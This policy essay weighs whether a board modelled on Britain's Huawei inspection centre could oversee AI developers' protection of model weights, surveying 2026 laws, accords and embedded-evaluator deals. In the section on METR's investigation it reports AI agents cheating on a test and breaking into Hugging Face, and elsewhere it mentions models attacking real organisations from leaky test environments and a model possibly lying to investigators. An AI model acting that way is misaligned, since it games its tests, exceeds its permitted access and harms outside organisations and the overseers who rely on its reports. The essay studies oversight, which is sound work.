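The main objection to publishing any of this is that an AI developer is a much narrower target than a country's telecoms networks. The Huawei board could safely describe flaws in general terms partly because Huawei equipment was spread over many products, versions and operators, so a reader who learned that its software contained overflows still had to do most of the searching. A report on Example AI names a company with a few important sites and one thing worth stealing, its model weights. Even from a remark as general as "weak on insiders", a thief could learn to look for an engineer in debt who might take a bribe,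 rather than write malware.

The damage from stolen weights would also be permanent, because the developer could not delete the thief's copy, whereas an operator can patch a base station after an attack.

How much a general remark helps a thief depends on what the thief already knows. In an invented example, a company has five ways in, one of them weak, and the thief gets one try. An attempt succeeds 30% of the time on the weak one and 5% of the time on any of the others.

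| | Chance of theft before publication | If the report names the weak route | If the company repairs it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief who guesses at random | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| A thief who has scouted and picks the weak route four times in five | 25% | 30% | 5% |

A thief who guesses at random has a one-in-five chance of choosing the weak route, where the success rate is 30%, and a four-in-five chance of choosing a route where it is 5%, which gives an overall chance of 10%. Naming the weak route raises that thief's chance from 10% to 30%, but raises the chance of a thief who has scouted the company only from 25% to 30%. The objection is therefore strongest for moderately capable criminals, whom developers say they can stop. It is much weaker for a state agency, which has probably done its own scouting.

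This is a good reason to name kinds of attacker immediately but withhold attack routes until the company has closed them. Anthropic's practice is similar. It says publicly that its protections are not meant to stop states or sophisticated insiders, which is a very large general weakness to admit. But it tries not to reveal which control has which weakness. In August, according to rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without revealing which six. In February, readers could still see which control the missing text was about, because a redaction mark appeared next to the rule about a second employee's approval.

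No public evidence suggests that these admissions have led to a theft. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice if somebody copied its weights.

The 92% figure is the line in the specimen most open to the objection. It reveals that some systems lack a second approver, so someone trying to recruit an insider there would need to bribe only one engineer instead of two. Publishing the figure is acceptable only because the examiners had tested a separate limit on those systems. If they hadn't, the board should withhold it until the company has dealt with the exceptions.

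AI models might learn from a board's reports on model weights, a risk that Huawei's board never had to consider. Anthropic withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data, where a future model might learn how to avoid being monitored. If a board takes this risk seriously, waiting to publish a weakness until it is fixed is better than describing it vaguely, because models are good at piecing together vague hints.

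Silence has drawbacks too, and the clearest example is the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, the company rated the risk from the production of known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without having considered its feedback platforms. In August it raised the February rating to low, and The Next Web quotes its admission that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anyone who relied on the published rating during those six months was relying on a mistake. The company corrected it on its own, and no outsider had been in a position to demand the correction.

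Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. Suppose four developers use similar software and all leave temporary copies of weights behind. If the first to notice keeps quiet, the other three stay exposed. The first developer could warn them privately, but that relies on rivals being willing to help each other.

Secrecy also leaves outsiders with questions that only the company can answer. After Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, the company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked what period and which models those runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. These questions concern what the review covered and whether it found every incident,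 and Anthropic could have answered them without helping an attacker.

A developer is badly placed to decide alone what is too dangerous to publish. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review the draft. The review included the criticism that the company had redacted an important incident in full when it could have published a general description. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but kept the incident redacted. A model reviewing its own developer is hardly an independent check. METR's role in 2025 is a better precedent because METR saw the withheld text and had no stake in hiding it.

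A board could also avoid revealing which developers are vulnerable by pooling its results, for example by reporting that two of four developers had failed a break-in exercise. But a thief who picked one of the four at random would still have a 50% chance of choosing one that failed, and customers and governments would not know which companies to press for improvements. Pooling makes sense while several developers share a weakness they have not yet repaired. The board can name them after they repair it.

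## Who could run such a board, and why would a developer submit to it?

Huawei let British inspectors read its code because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted in 2016 that the company was on course to keep its 2013 promise to invest and spend £1.3 billion in the country. The government could threaten that business by advising operators against Huawei or, as a last resort, by forcing them to stop buying from it. An embarrassing report each year was less damaging to Huawei than losing the market would have been. In 2019 Huawei repeated the Board's claim that finding the defects showed that the oversight model worked.

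The arrangement depended on Huawei having something to gain. The government announced the 5G ban in July 2020. By the end of that year Huawei had let the managing director's letter of authority lapse, and the NCSC soon complained that a contract limited its choice of products. Both may have had innocent causes, but Huawei had little reason to help once its equipment was due to be removed.

### What a government could hold over a developer

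Illinois comes closest to making an AI developer's access to a market conditional. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Under the text that the state Senate passed, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that such state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based.

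The statement is easy to file, though. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, it asks for addresses, ownership and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Fines for other breaches are up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading ones. Britain, by contrast, could take away all of Huawei's business in the country.

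A government has more power over a company that needs its consent. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to become a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public mission as well as profit. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. One requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Either state could also have asked for yearly inspections, though a state rarely gets a second opportunity of this kind.

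Government contracts could provide steadier pressure, because an agency can make an inspection a condition of buying, but this works only if the agency is willing to go without the model. Liability may be more promising. The Illinois text forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that has published claims about its security therefore has some reason to let an outsider check them.

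Developers also have their own reasons to submit to a board. They want customers to trust them, and they would rather choose their own inspectors than have a legislature choose for them. They also get free help finding security flaws. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI combined them with a trick on the AI agent itself to build an attack that worked about half the time.

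These motives lead a company to accept testing, but not necessarily public reports. OpenAI benefited from CAISI's work privately and then published its own account. If it had refused a public report, it would have lost only some credibility. A developer would submit to a board like Huawei's only if refusing would hurt it more than bad publicity would, and by December 2026 no government had put a developer in that position.

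### A developer at home and a vendor from abroad

Britain could criticise Huawei without criticising a British company. The reports embarrassed the officials who had let Huawei in, but they didn't lower the value of anything the country owned.

The United States would be in a different position with OpenAI or Anthropic. A federal board that reported that America's best developer could not keep out Chinese spies would be publicizing a weakness in what the government regards as a national asset. Investors would react, and Congress would ask why officials had allowed it. The government might also be relying on the same models for its own work. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he was unwilling to impede the industry. An official who wanted to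 publish bad news about these companies would have little support.

A domestic government has advantages in running such a board. It can pass laws that bind the company, give its staff security clearances and warn it about particular spies. It also has a stronger interest than anyone abroad in keeping the weights safe. A board it ran would probably inspect well in private but report very little publicly.

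Britain would find it easier to be frank about an American developer but harder to make one cooperate. Huawei would have lost a valuable market by refusing. An American AI company could delay releasing its newest model in Britain and lose a modest share of its sales, while British customers fell behind. The US government might also object if a foreign intelligence agency, even a friendly one, held a detailed account of how leading American companies protect their models.

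### What the arrangements of 2026 require

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company agreed to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether its controls work. These controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack systems they shouldn't. The reproduced text does not mention the theft of weights, though an auditor could interpret "cybersecurity" broadly enough to include it. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's directors, and the companies did not promise to report anything to the public.

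Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore pick an auditor and agree on an easy test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the accord a giant loophole. The gap is plainly there, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them.

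Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the Illinois law requires a large developer's published framework to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfer. "Unreleased" probably means weights the company hasn't given away, but a lawyer could argue that it covers only models not yet on sale. Under the Senate's text, the audits begin in 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

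This is the only US arrangement, in force or forthcoming, that would regularly make an outsider's findings about weight security public, but it has three large gaps.

- The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. A company that promises to stop only amateurs can pass by stopping amateurs.
- The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but a strict auditor can still lose the next year's contract.
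- The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Spies who copy a model and quietly study it would not trigger the duty.

New York passed a similar audit requirement and then removed it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobbying against the Illinois bill, so at least two of the companies affected seem willing to accept such audits.

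California has a registry of AI auditors. The public can use a registry to see who offers audits, but a registry alone doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that Illinois had the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement.

The European Union has more direct power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to have adequate cybersecurity for the models and the computers they run on. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its requests that August covered security practices. This power is the closest equivalent to Britain's leverage over Huawei, because Europe is a large market and the main developers are foreign. But companies send their answers to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets, and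 neither has to publish a report on what the Commission finds.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, though no law required either company to do so.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, do other significant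 business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and HCSEC would have failed the first because Huawei owned it.

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its redactions, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, along with office space and company computers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can insist on redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

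Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more than SecureBio and publish without approval. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR may have won its terms partly through hard bargaining.

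None of this is specifically about weight security. METR may publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which could include weight security. But ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* lists Accenture's tasks as attacking the models to expose flaws, checking whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards.

The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. HCSEC needed about 40 people to review one company's products in Britain, though it read code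 line by line and METR does not.

OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will study one large training run, Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's own tests of model behaviour, and Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. None of the assignments covers weight security or whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Thezvi concludes that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised.

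The publication terms also vary. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

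Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful. That caution would hamper a weights inspector, who would have to rely on staff interviews.

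| Arrangement | Covers weight security? | Must anyone publish findings? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not mentioned | No |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Possible for METR, not a stated task | No, but METR may |
| OpenAI's evaluators | No | Apollo has agreed to; the others have varying terms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, a summary and a redacted report |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No public inspection report |

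### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so it is the best available evidence of how public reporting by outsiders works when a developer controls their access.

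OpenAI granted the access and could have refused it. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models were involved, what they did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such cases, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. They agreed to leave out how far the intruders had got, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its investigation and repairs were adequate.

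OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure over the following days. Anyone worried about model weights would first want to know whether those agents could have reached any, but the investigation's dates and subject both excluded that question.

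Within these limits, the researchers had good access, and it improved. They planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 records chosen by a much simpler search. The researchers then checked for gaps themselves by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

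Huawei had sent HCSEC incomplete code for years before anyone corrected the problem. METR's problem lasted about two weeks, partly because OpenAI cooperated and partly because the researchers could test for completeness. A weights inspector could similarly use sampling to check whether a company's list of machines is complete.

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly or use the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, although other copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied to them. HCSEC's analysts, by contrast, wrote much of their own scanning software, so they did not depend on Huawei's.

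OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report had over a hundred direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained. METR was allowed to state at the top of the report whether any important omission was left unexplained in the text, and it said none was. That statement serves roughly the same purpose as the Huawei board's remark that there was no confidential annex, but it is more informative because the redactions are marked.

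METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote in a footnote that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. The same problem will affect anyone who needs a company's goodwill to return. The NCSC had much less reason to worry about this, because Huawei could not easily send it away.

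OpenAI published its own account on the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had not seen that account and did not vouch for it, though a hurried reader could easily have assumed otherwise.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes with or without the airline's consent. This criticism seems a little harsh, because the investigation told the public a great deal it would not otherwise have known. But the restrictions excluded the questions about security, which a weights board would exist to answer.

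Publication terms also differed between projects, even for the same evaluator. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a second METR and Redwood project at OpenAI that overlapped with the first.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but not edit the report |
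| Review of OpenAI's monitoring system | Keep the 61-page report private, allow a broad public summary and redact it without METR being free to say so |
| Hugging Face investigation | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say whether anything important was missing |
| Work inside Anthropic from October | Require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public |

Readers who don't know which rules applied to a board can't tell what it means when its report leaves something out. The Huawei board's rules had gaps, but they stayed much the same for seven years, and readers could look them up.

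### The candidates

The ratings here are rough judgements, and they assume the laws and policies of late 2026.

| Who would run it | Access | Skill against state attackers | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC with the UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | High | Fairly good | Proven with Huawei, if ministers agree |
| CAISI with the National Security Agency | Voluntary, but Congress could require it | Very high | Weak | Poor |
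| A private auditor | By contract, or under Illinois law | Mixed | Weak if the developer chooses it | Depends on the contract or law |
| A mixed board | Whatever its government can secure | As good as the agency behind it | Good if the company can't block findings | Good if a law requires reports |

The NCSC has done this before, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) knows the models and the companies, but neither has enough access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version. These safeguards were against misuse, not theft. Still, a board that can find a flaw but can't confirm the fix would have to take the developer's word for the most important part of its report.

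The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, probably knows more than anyone about how a state would steal weights. CAISI has shown that it can find serious flaws in a developer's products. Together they would be the most capable inspectors, but also the least likely to publish their findings. A White House order of June 2026 called for a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Although the order doesn't concern how well companies guard their models, it suggests that the results of an NSA inspection would be classified too.

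Private auditors could start soonest. The main question is who pays. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested a common fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. The second idea would address the main weakness of the Illinois law. A state could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each developer and send the developer the bill. Huawei paid for HCSEC for a decade, and this was tolerable largely because GCHQ had the main say in who ran it.

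Expertise is harder to secure. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's work on weight security, has as strong a claim to it as any private firm. Yet SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how one of Irregular's supposedly sealed test environments could reach the internet, and customers' models attacked real organisations from it. Irregular found and fixed one underlying fault behind the cases its customers had disclosed. An inspector of weight security would handle information more dangerous than a test environment, so it would need outside inspection too.

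On a mixed board modelled on the Huawei Oversight Board, the developer would be a member, and a security agency would chair the board and make the final decisions. The board could hire private testers and use secret knowledge about attackers without publishing it. In theory, this combines the strengths of the other kinds of board.

But the telecom operators on the Huawei board have no obvious replacement. BT and Vodafone wanted Huawei's flaws fixed because the equipment was in their own networks. If somebody steals an AI model, the developer's customers can keep using it, and most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer. Rival developers would understand the evidence, but they would also learn from it and might want a bad result. Cloud companies hold copies of the weights, so the board would be judging them as well. Insurers might be the best choice if they sold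 cover against theft, since they would lose money by believing a false reassurance.

Of these, a mixed board with assigned private testers looks best to me. Britain or the European Union would probably be a franker host than the United States, but only the US government has easy access to most of the people, buildings and machines involved. This mismatch is the main practical obstacle, and choosing better board members wouldn't remove it.

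### Has anyone proposed copying HCSEC?

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed or criticised an HCSEC for AI developers. This is slightly surprising, because people in the field often look for precedents. Anthropic cited bank examiners, the LessWrong reader cited crash investigators, and Brundage cited financial auditors as a warning about what happens when the audited company pays the auditors.

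Some proposals share parts of the design. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one. Virginia has told its officials to study the same idea. Licensing would give the government some control over who does the checking, as GCHQ had through its appointments at HCSEC, but developers would still choose which licensed organization to hire. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations whenever AI agents cause a serious incident. Those investigations would produce reports only after something had gone wrong, whereas HCSEC tested equipment every year.

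Criticism of embedded evaluators would apply more strongly to a copy of HCSEC. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and possible conflicts of interest. HCSEC's staff were on Huawei's payroll, but they could be blunt because an intelligence agency backed them and Huawei needed the British market. A developer that set up a similar centre today, with the same salaries and locked building but no government backing, would in effect have an internal security team.
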